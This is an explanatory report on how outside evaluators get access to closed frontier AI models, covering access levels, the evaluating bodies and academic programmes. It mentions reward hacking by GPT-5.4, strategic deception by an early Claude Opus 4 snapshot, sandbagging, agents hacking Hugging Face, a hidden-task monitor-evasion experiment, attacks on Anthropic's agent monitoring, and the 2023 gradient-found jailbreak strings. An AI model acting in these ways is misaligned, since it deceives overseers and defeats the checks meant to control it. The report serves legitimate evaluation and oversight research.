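# Third-party research centres with secure access to frontier AI models

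## Frontier models, evaluations and levels of access

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train and own them are called developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Third-party access allows people outside a developer to test or study its frontier models. Third-party evaluators are separate organisations, such as university groups, nonprofits or private firms, that test these models or review the developer's safety practices. They want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, whether it deceives its users, and whether the developer's safeguards work. The developer usually decides who gets access, what they may see and how long they have.

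### Why the strongest models are closed

In practice, a language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well and behaves roughly as the developer wants. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the model "closed", storing the file on their own servers and letting customers exchange text with the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

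The strongest models are closed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures their lead in cyber skills. The best open-weight model AISI had tested, GLM-5.2, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. These figures cover only cyber skills, and the true gap may be slightly smaller because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. Still, outside researchers can do whatever they like to a model that performs like last winter's best, but very little to the best models of this summer.

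Developers have commercial reasons for keeping a model's weights private, since the weights are expensive to produce and are what the company sells. They also have a safety reason, because a developer can monitor a closed model, ban abusive users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, but permanently loses these abilities once it publishes the weights. Developers also keep other information secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company withholds some safety information from the public because malicious actors could use it or because it is commercially sensitive, like details of computing power and training. Anthropic's remedy is to show the material to outside evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

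### What an evaluator might ask to see

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. The intermediate numbers are its activations. At the end it produces a raw score, or logit, for every token it could write next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score z(i), then

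p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The software then picks a token according to these probabilities and the process starts again. Sampling settings control how the picking works, for instance how often an unlikely token gets a chance. The logarithm of p(i) is the token's log-probability, and adding up the log-probabilities of every token in an answer gives the log-probability of the whole answer.

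An ordinary user sees only the tokens a model outputs, which makes rare behaviour hard to detect. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999^1000) of seeing it at least once. With access to log-probabilities, she can calculate the chance of that answer directly. This method works best when the answer is short and fixed, as in a multiple-choice question. It works less well for a laboratory protocol, which can be worded in thousands of ways, or for a model that reasons at length before answering, since it may reach the same answer by many routes.

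An evaluator may also want to change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill, bring out one it already has, or make it less likely to refuse requests. All training depends on a loss function, a formula for how wrong the model's output is, and on gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would raise or lower that loss. An evaluator who is allowed to choose the loss function can decide what the model is trained to do better.

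A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights that the developer saved during training. A helpful-only model is a version that answers any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company makes such versions by further training and gives some outside testers access to them. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the intermediate steps a model writes out before its final answer. Most products also use classifiers, which are separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

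### Evaluations, benchmarks, red teaming and audits

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so that different models' scores can be compared. Benchmark questions can leak, and a model trained on the answers will score too high. This problem is called contamination, and some benchmark builders guard against it by keeping a held-out set of questions secret.

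In red teaming, a tester acts as a malicious user and looks for ways past the model's safeguards. OpenAI distinguishes this from expert probing, in which specialists try the model on realistic work from their own field and judge how useful it is. An audit is broader than any of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An auditor might never query the model, and might instead read the minutes of the meeting that approved its release. Developers publish their test results and describe their safeguards in a system card, which is often the first thing an auditor would want to check.

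Much of what evaluators ask for is meant to help them interpret scores. A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill, that it refused, or that it was sandbagging, which is deliberately doing worse than it could. A high score can come from contamination or from reward hacking, where the model finds a shortcut that earns the marks without doing the task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example of reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, and the estimate dropped to about 6 hours.

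A model's score also depends on the test set-up. Evaluators run the model inside a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts, and they set a token budget. When AISI raised that budget tenfold on a simulated network attack, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget tested. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. If it falls short, the score is a lower bound on ability, and a reader who treats it as an upper bound will think the model safer than it is.

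### Testing after release, before release and during training

Anyone with an account can test a model after release, but any harm may already have begun by then. They test the product with its filters on and a limit on the number of requests, and the developer can change it without telling them.

Testing before release can still affect the decision to launch. The developer gives the evaluator private API access to a late checkpoint, usually for days or weeks, and the evaluator reports back. Most serious outside testing has taken this form, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). But the model may keep changing while the evaluators work, so the version they test may differ from the one the public gets.

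Testing during training follows a model through a series of checkpoints and, often, through its use by the developer's own staff. The case for it is that companies use models internally long before they sell them. Apollo Research, a firm that specialises in testing for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise in that period, when a test of the final checkpoint comes too late. Outsiders have only just begun this work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six of the firm's people would spend four months inside OpenAI, studying models through training, evaluation and internal use. An embedded evaluator is a third party who works inside the developer in this way, with access close to that of its own staff.

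### The three parts of access

"Access" to a model can mean a week with a chat window or a month with the training records. The most detailed attempt to distinguish kinds of access is *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026), an earlier paper with the same lead author as *Embedded Assessments*. It divides access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells her about it, and how much time she gets.

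The first part of the scheme uses three labels that are common in the field. **Black-box access** means sending inputs and reading outputs. In this scheme, it may also include a helpful-only version of the model, several checkpoints, the raw reasoning traces and a switch to turn the classifiers off. An evaluator with all this can tell whether the model refused a task or failed at it, and can often see in the trace where an answer went wrong. But there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the result depends heavily on how cleverly the evaluator chooses them.

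**Grey-box access** lets evaluators see some of a model's internals and make some changes. They can fine-tune the model on their own data, alter the sampling settings, read logits and log-probabilities, see the classifier results for each message, and observe some activations. Fine-tuning lets them train the model towards the behaviour they are looking for instead of guessing at the right prompt, which gives a better idea of the worst the model could do.

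**White-box access** is full access to a model's activations, gradients, logits and classifiers, plus the ability to fine-tune it with a loss function the evaluator chooses. The evaluator can use gradients to search for inputs that break a safeguard, change activations mid-calculation to see the effect, or train a probe, a small program that checks the activations for signs of, say, dishonesty. The developer does not strictly have to hand over the weights for any of this, because structured access lets the evaluator run set operations through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Each deeper level of access does expose more that a rival or an attacker could use.

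Definitions of these labels vary. Brundage and colleagues count reasoning traces as grey-box, and put helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning in a fourth class, "outside-the-box", with source code and company documents. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after something has gone wrong, uses "grey-box" for the access of a business that runs someone else's model, which includes logs, prompts and records of tool use but none of the model's internals. A developer and an evaluator could therefore agree on "grey-box access" and mean different things by it, so listing the permitted operations is safer than relying on the label.

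The second part of access, information, covers the training data, how the developer has configured the model for use, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Disclosure on each can range from a bare outline to the full records. The third part is time. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less mostly have to rely on their existing tools, and that they find the obvious problems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a week at most.

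More of one element of access can partly make up for a shortage of another. Log-probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs, which helps when time is short. But extensive training records are of little use to an evaluator who has only four days to read them. Similarly, a complete description of the training data will not reliably reveal a hidden behaviour that can only be found by examining the model's internals.

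### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into three access levels, each including everything in the previous level. In the summary below, dual-use topics are those with both legitimate and harmful applications, and a system prompt is the standing set of instructions a developer places before the user's input.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries by API; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; reasoning traces; classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on custom data; control of sampling; log-probabilities; classifier responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; custom loss functions; full access to classifiers |
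| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; included dual-use topics; domains of fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents of the datasets; how the developer selected and filtered them |
| Configuration | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Settings for tools, data connections and sampling | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Assertions about the results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
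| Safeguards | List of safeguards; design and measured performance of filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. They think developers could offer AL2 today. AL3 was more experimental. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

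The levels are well separated by model access but rather poorly by time. Charnock and colleagues say an AL1 evaluator has too little time to design new tests, but the AL1 minimum of 20 business days is longer than the three weeks they call short, and AL2 has the same minimum. They also describe AL1 as the "minimal information" level, although it already includes the design and performance of the safety filters. They present the scheme as a starting point based on what companies had made public, and it works better as a checklist than as a scale.

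### One question at three levels

In this example, an evaluator has to find out, before release, whether a new model would help an untrained person with virology laboratory work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models already outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, so the evaluator wants to know how much this model adds and whether its safeguards keep that help from people who would misuse it. The scores that follow are invented.

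At AL1 she starts with a benchmark, perhaps the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which OpenAI lists among the outside evaluations it has supported. The version meant for release scores 10%, mostly because it refuses, and the helpful-only version scores 35%. The 25-point gap roughly measures how much the safeguards hold back. By switching the classifiers off separately, she can work out how much of the gap is due to them and how much to the model's own training. She can use the traces to see which wrong answers came from bad virology and which from a misread question. She can also bring in virologists to try their own scenarios, as OpenAI did with a helpful-only model before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's experts scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

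She does not know whether 35% is the model's limit, because better prompts might have raised the score to 50%. She knows which dual-use topics were in the training data but cannot check whether the benchmark's questions were too. If the developer tells her that its internal tests agree with hers, she cannot verify this.

AL2 lets her fine-tune the helpful-only model. She uses worked examples of laboratory troubleshooting that don't overlap with the benchmark, and the score rises to 55%, so 35% was not the most the model could achieve. The training may have uncovered knowledge the model already had, or it may have taught the model some virology. The first is more likely if a few dozen examples are enough to raise the score. On the multiple-choice questions, the log-probabilities show her whether the model was nearly right or guessing, and the classifier responses show which dangerous requests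 got past the filters. She can also compare her methods with the developer's, which may explain why their results differ.

Fine-tuning takes computing power and skill, though, which an evaluator may lack even with permission to do it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It then asked outside assessors to criticise the method over several weeks, on the grounds that few organisations outside the large developers could have run the experiment. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments. This work was useful, but the assessors were reviewing OpenAI's experiment rather than running their own, and an evaluator with AL2 access and a small budget may also be limited to reviewing.

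With AL3 she can investigate why the model gave a wrong answer. She tells the model to fail some harmless biology questions on purpose, records the activations, and trains a probe to distinguish deliberate failure from lack of knowledge. Then she runs the probe on the virology results. If it responds strongly to the wrong answers, she has grounds to suspect sandbagging, though she would want to confirm the result another way because a probe can pick up an irrelevant feature. She can also use the detailed account of the datasets to help judge whether the benchmark had leaked, check the developer's claims against its full transcripts, and use the filter thresholds to aim her attacks at the weakest point.

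Some things remain unknown even then. The evaluator's worst finding is only a lower bound on what more determined users could get the model to do, and the developer may update the model a month after launch. She also can't learn from any amount of access to the weights whether a real novice could get the experiment to work with the model's advice. Laboratory work also depends on practice and equipment, so she would need a trial with human participants to measure that.

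### Four views of who should have access

The three levels describe how deep access goes, but not who should get it. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) had already treated who gets access as a separate choice, alongside which part of the model to share and what kind of use to allow. According to the paper, access that is too loose can irreversibly spread dangerous capabilities, while restricting it too much can delay safety research and leave the decisions to a few companies.

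There are four views on who should have access to frontier models and on what terms. The first is that universities and nonprofits in general should have access, because many independent researchers will find what a few miss. The second, which developers have tended to prefer, is that a small number of trusted assessors should have access under contract. The third is that evaluators should work inside the companies, and the fourth is that the law should require access so that it no longer depends on a company's goodwill. Supporters of these views disagree about how much evaluators would find with deeper access, whether anyone can make that access secure, who should control what evaluators publish, and which outside benchmarks developers will accept and act on.

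## The organisations that test frontier models from outside

Most of the organisations that now test frontier models did not exist in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Before the launch, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to a team at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in California. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could get money, copy itself to another computer and resist shutdown. The team could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the version OpenAI released. Later that year the team became METR.

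Access then grew gradually. In August 2024, the US government's AI institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered testing before and after release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. For GPT-5, in summer 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. But Apollo Research noted in September 2026 that, until recently, outsiders had often tested only the final checkpoint.

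The largest step came on 16 November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the four may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers, depending on the assessment.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, gives outside testers three functions: confirming that the developer's tests are sound, trying independent methods, and adding to the developer's capacity. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, repeats this list. Adding capacity is closer to contracting than to oversight, and some of the organisations below do both.

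### Nonprofits

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of them. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes about half the time. Most of the tasks used for the first version took people eight hours or less. METR added longer tasks, but its *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the larger set as nearly saturated, so the tasks no longer separate the strongest models well.

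METR has shifted some of its work from measuring what agents can do to studying what they might do unasked, and whether anyone would notice. In one experiment, it gave agents an ordinary task and a hidden second one, and had another model watch for the hidden task. Whether the watching model detected it depended on how strong that model was compared with the agent. METR also investigated an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

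Donations pay for nearly all of this. The first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative that, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), also backed parallel work on misuse at the research institute RAND. METR's other listed donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and AISI, which is itself an evaluator. METR also earns some income from a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, which developers normally charge for, so the companies cover part of the cost of testing their models.

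METR has had some of the deepest access of any outsider. It has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, as METR reported in March. In October it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its November agreement with OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR may sample checkpoints from that run, read records of the attempts, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged.

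SecureBio works on biological risk. It builds tests of whether a model can help with laboratory work on dangerous pathogens, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and it has tested OpenAI models before release. It relies mainly on philanthropic grants. Two of its staff helped write *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard under which developers should explain what each chemical or biological evaluation measures, how they ran it and how the result affected decisions. Making results from different evaluators comparable is harder. NTI (2026), a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, has set up a working group on this problem. The group will use only public information and general discussion, and it treats a result as describing a whole configuration, including the system prompt, tools and safeguards.

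Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco, builds tools for examining how AI systems behave. Its main tool, Docent, helps people search the long records that AI agents produce. A test of 100 tasks can generate thousands of pages of records, and a reader who sees only the score may miss reward hacking. Transluce also investigates incidents and has announced an evaluation on mental health. It is one of OpenAI's four assessors and is funded by grants and donations.

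The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) studies how to audit AI developers. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, launched it in January 2026. He compared AI with vacuum cleaners, whose batteries are tested by independent laboratories before sale (Fortune, 2026). So far, the institute has focused more on defining AI audits, as described earlier, than on running tests itself.

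Epoch AI tracks trends in computing power, cost and capability. It also builds benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose development OpenAI funded. Its other funding comes from grants, donations and commissioned research. Epoch mostly runs models through the same APIs that customers use, which is usually enough because scoring a model's answers to mathematics problems doesn't require access to its internals.

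### Companies

Apollo Research began as a nonprofit project, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records an early grant. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet growing demand. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a team to sell software for monitoring AI agents. Philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one board seat, with a second to follow, for directors independent of the company and its funders.

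Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists sixteen assessments between August 2024 and July 2026, with twelve for OpenAI, three for Anthropic, one for Meta and none for Google. Many used a pre-release checkpoint. In May 2025, an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI goes much further than these tests, also covering training data, records of interventions during training, and flagged behaviour from internal use.

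Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. In 2025 it received the o3 checkpoints, as did METR and Apollo. Irregular has raised $80 million from investors including Sequoia Capital and also earns fees from developers.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a model represent. Its investors include Anthropic. At OpenAI, Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no precedent for such white-box work on a closed model. But the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also notes a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

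Artificial Analysis compares models on intelligence, speed and price, and sells more detailed data to businesses. It tests models through APIs, sometimes before release. Readers get comparisons across many developers within days of a launch. But its tests cannot show what a model would do without its safeguards.

Large consultancies have also entered the field. Accenture agreed in January 2026 to buy Faculty, a London AI company whose business included safety testing. Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). The company's head of AI told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model writes code with security holes. A consultant working for a bank usually sees only the bank's own logs, prompts and settings, on a model that somebody else controls.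 This can be a good way to find out whether a particular product is safe to use, but it reveals little about what the underlying model can do.

Tech Policy Press describes many assessors as small and therefore at risk of depending financially on the companies they test. METR has avoided direct payment from developers by finding donors. Apollo and Irregular have raised money from investors, who will eventually want them to have customers, and the developers are among the most obvious ones.

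### Government institutes

The UK's AISI began in 2023 with an initial £100 million from the government. It assessed 30 models in its first two years, and developers gave it many of them before release. It tests models' skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, how well their safeguards resist attack, and whether humans could lose control of them. In 2025, Anthropic let AISI and its US counterpart attack versions of Anthropic's models with and without safeguards, and shared the scores that its classifiers gave to messages. The institutes could tell from these scores whether a failed attack had come close, so they could find weaknesses much faster than an ordinary user could.

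The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Hurel and colleagues say its mandate has since narrowed to centre on national security, which includes looking for back doors and hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. It still tests American models under voluntary agreements. NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations, including METR, that works on how to measure AI. NIST has dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and shifted its focus to innovation and adoption.

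Other countries have followed. According to the AI Security Institute (2026), the international network of such bodies has ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. The members met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare methods. The network, founded in 2024, has also removed "safety" from its name.

| Body | Main focus | Who pays | Deepest access publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
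| METR | Autonomous agents; loss of control | Donors, including AISI; a small EU contract; free tokens from developers | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring data from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Apollo Research | Scheming | Investors, customers, some philanthropy | Selected checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems inside OpenAI |
| Transluce | Agent behaviour; incidents | Grants and donations | Agreement for an assessment inside OpenAI |
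| SecureBio | Biological risk | Grants | Models before release |
| Epoch AI | Trends and benchmarks | Grants, donations, commissioned work | Mostly public APIs |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | Investors, fees | Early checkpoints and launch candidates |
| Goodfire | Model internals | Investors, customers | Internals of OpenAI models in training |
| Artificial Analysis | Comparison of models | Business customers | APIs, sometimes before release |
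| UK AISI | Security and safety | UK government | Models before release; versions without safeguards; classifier scores |
| CAISI | National security | US government | Models before release; versions without safeguards; classifier scores |

Several of these entries are agreements from November 2026 whose results have not yet appeared. Before then, the last column would have listed mostly late checkpoints and APIs.

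### What universities do, and on which models

Universities do much of the research on how to evaluate AI, but they have had far less of this private access. None of OpenAI's four assessors is a university. Academics who want to study a model's internals mostly use open-weight models, and when they compare closed models, they generally use the public API. A good deal of their work examines what developers and evaluators have published, so it doesn't require a model.

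The tools that give the deepest access to a model's internals are at Northeastern University in Boston, home of the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which started in 2024 with $9 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF). NDIF addresses researchers' lack of hardware for studying large models. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A common type of research server with eight chips holds only 640 gigabytes, so few university groups can run the model at full precision, let alone experiment on its internals.

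NDIF runs AI models on shared computers. A researcher writes an experiment on her own machine, for example one that records the activations in layer 40 and then sets some of them to zero. The software sends the experiment to the shared system, which performs those steps while the model runs and returns the results. This is structured access, and in principle a developer could offer the same service for a closed model. NDIF has to work with models whose weights are public, so its users study systems some months behind the frontier.

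Results from open models sometimes apply to closed ones. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their colleagues used the gradients of open-weight models to search for strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, would make the models answer it. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose internals the researchers could not see. The success rate varied widely between models and was much lower on Claude. Open models can therefore be useful for discovering a type of weakness, but researchers need to test the closed model to learn how serious the weakness is there.

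Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs HELM, a project that tests many language models on the same tasks under the same conditions. The first version, in 2022, covered 30 models. Most of the closed ones were available through an API, and a few developers gave the team access to models that the public could not use. Another Stanford project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores developers on what they disclose and needs no access to the models.

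Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard does for agents roughly what HELM did for language models. Its first large study, in 2025, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in more than 21,000 runs and cost about $40,000. Because the team had kept full records of its runs, it could search them with a language model, and it found agents taking shortcuts, such as looking up a benchmark's answers online. The team still could not see the hidden reasoning of closed models.

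Students and staff at Berkeley started Chatbot Arena in 2023. Visitors ask a question, see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Developers began submitting models before release to see how they would rank, which gave the academic project an unusual kind of early access. However, the votes measure what people prefer. The project became a company in 2025.

The first AI Agent Index, led by researchers at MIT, covered 67 systems and found that developers reported an outside safety evaluation for fewer than one in ten. Harvard's Belfer Center later studied the evaluations themselves in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), which gathers 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. A single company could not do this kind of research internally.

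Oxford works mainly on methods and governance. Its Internet Institute led a 2025 review of whether 445 benchmarks measure what they are supposed to measure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brings evaluators and companies together. At a 2025 summit that it co-hosted, MLCommons (2025), a consortium that builds benchmarks, asked 34 organisations to work out which tests they would want before approving an agent that could place orders or issue refunds. The University of Edinburgh hosts a similar coalition, EvalEval, with Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI. EvalEval studies the quality of evaluations, including how poorly people document them.

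Some academics get closer to frontier models by taking a second post. Jacob Steinhardt teaches at Berkeley and runs Transluce, whose chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, also has a research position at MIT. Zico Kolter, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers behind the 2023 attack, joined OpenAI's board the following year. These arrangements bring academic skill into the evaluations, but they don't help doctoral students at universities whose professors have no such connections.

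### Researcher-access programmes

Developers also help researchers who apply, mostly with free API use. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has granted up to $1,000 in credit per project, and Anthropic has a similar programme for work on AI safety. The Princeton study would have needed forty OpenAI grants of that size. Credits make black-box research cheaper but generally don't give researchers deeper access to the models.

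OpenAI went further in December 2024, when it invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. *Early access for safety testing* suggested that applicants build new evaluations or develop controlled demonstrations of serious harm that existing models could not cause. This access was much closer to what professional evaluators get. But the company presented it as an addition to its formal testing, and applications closed on 10 January 2025, after about three weeks. Because it was a single call for proposals, researchers could not plan a programme of work around it.

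The main public scheme in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which the NSF launched in January 2024 with other agencies and private partners. It gives researchers supercomputer time, cloud computing, datasets and some access to commercial models. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects. Anthropic offered API access to ten researchers working on climate change. In 2025, the NSF invited bids to run an operations centre that would turn the pilot into a lasting programme.

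NAIRR can fund the computing that an academic needs to fine-tune or examine a large open-weight model, but it cannot give them more access to the internals of a closed model such as GPT-5 than any other customer has.

### The AI Evaluator Forum

Until late 2025, each evaluator negotiated its terms alone. That December, several of them launched the AI Evaluator Forum at an event in San Diego. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page. Transluce's invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, AVERI, RAND, the University of Illinois and elsewhere. One was Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of CAISI who is now Transluce's head of governance.

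The Forum published its first standard, AEF-1, at the launch. It is a checklist of minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, including conditions on access, independence and transparency. Evaluators can cite it when a developer proposes weaker terms, and readers can use it to judge a finished report. The Forum counts work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio among the early uses. All three are evaluators, and the standard will matter more once developers also accept it as the normal starting point for contracts.

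The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) followed public calls by the heads of several AI companies to embed outside evaluators in their firms. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, keep editorial control and be safe from retaliation. More than 200 people have signed in a personal capacity, including professors from Stanford, Princeton, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford.

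The Forum has twelve member organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of them are too close to the industry to count as independent. He traces money and staff moving between AI companies, evaluators and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has long funded work on AI risk. The Forum's letter treats embedded evaluators as a complement to greater public transparency and to "additional, broader forms of access for independent researchers", so it does not ask developers to rely on such organisations alone.

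## The case for wide access for universities and nonprofits

Supporters of wide access think any serious researcher at a university or nonprofit should be able to study a frontier model, even if the developer dislikes the research question. They argue that outsiders bring knowledge and methods that developers lack, and that a few chosen partners will leave most risks unexamined. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, say outside researchers can spot new risks and check developers' claims. The people who built a system may overlook a flaw because they share the assumptions behind its design. Harrington and Vermeulen also think no single outside organisation, including a government institute, could have enough kinds of expertise to do this work alone.

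*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists dozens of flaws that outsiders have found in publicly sold AI products. Some researchers got past safeguards by writing in languages that rarely appear in training data. Others used developers' own fine-tuning services to remove a model's safeguards without being detected. An artist found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". These people needed little more than a customer's access, so their work is better evidence for letting many people test models than for giving them access to the internals.

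Developers choose their outside testers narrowly. Harrington and Vermeulen studied six developers in 2024 and found that outsiders who tested models before release mostly worked on risks the company already considered important. Contracts also affect independence. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) distinguishes in-house testing (first-party), research under contract (second-party) and research with no contract (third-party). By these definitions, the work that METR and Apollo Research agreed to do inside OpenAI is second-party, although both are usually called third-party evaluators.

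Outsiders would need less access if companies published more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because many of the questions and some of the companies had changed. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, and most said little about how people use their models. Researchers cannot find out either by sending prompts, however many they are allowed.

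### What researchers asked for in 2023

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) is the most detailed early study of what outside researchers need. Developers had begun to keep their best models closed, and Bucknall and Trager wanted to find the least access that would still let outsiders do useful safety research. They built on structured access, which Toby Shevlane set out in 2022 as an alternative to either publishing a model or withholding it.

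One study started with 66 papers on AI safety and recorded which models each paper studied and what its authors could do with them. Of the 37 papers from private firms and labs, 26 studied a model that the authors' own organisation had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did. Ten of the academic papers used open models, five used an API and two used a mixture. Access also varied with the kind of research. A third of the papers that evaluated models relied on an API alone, but none of the papers on interpretability or alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) did. Researchers in those two fields worked on open models or on their own company's.

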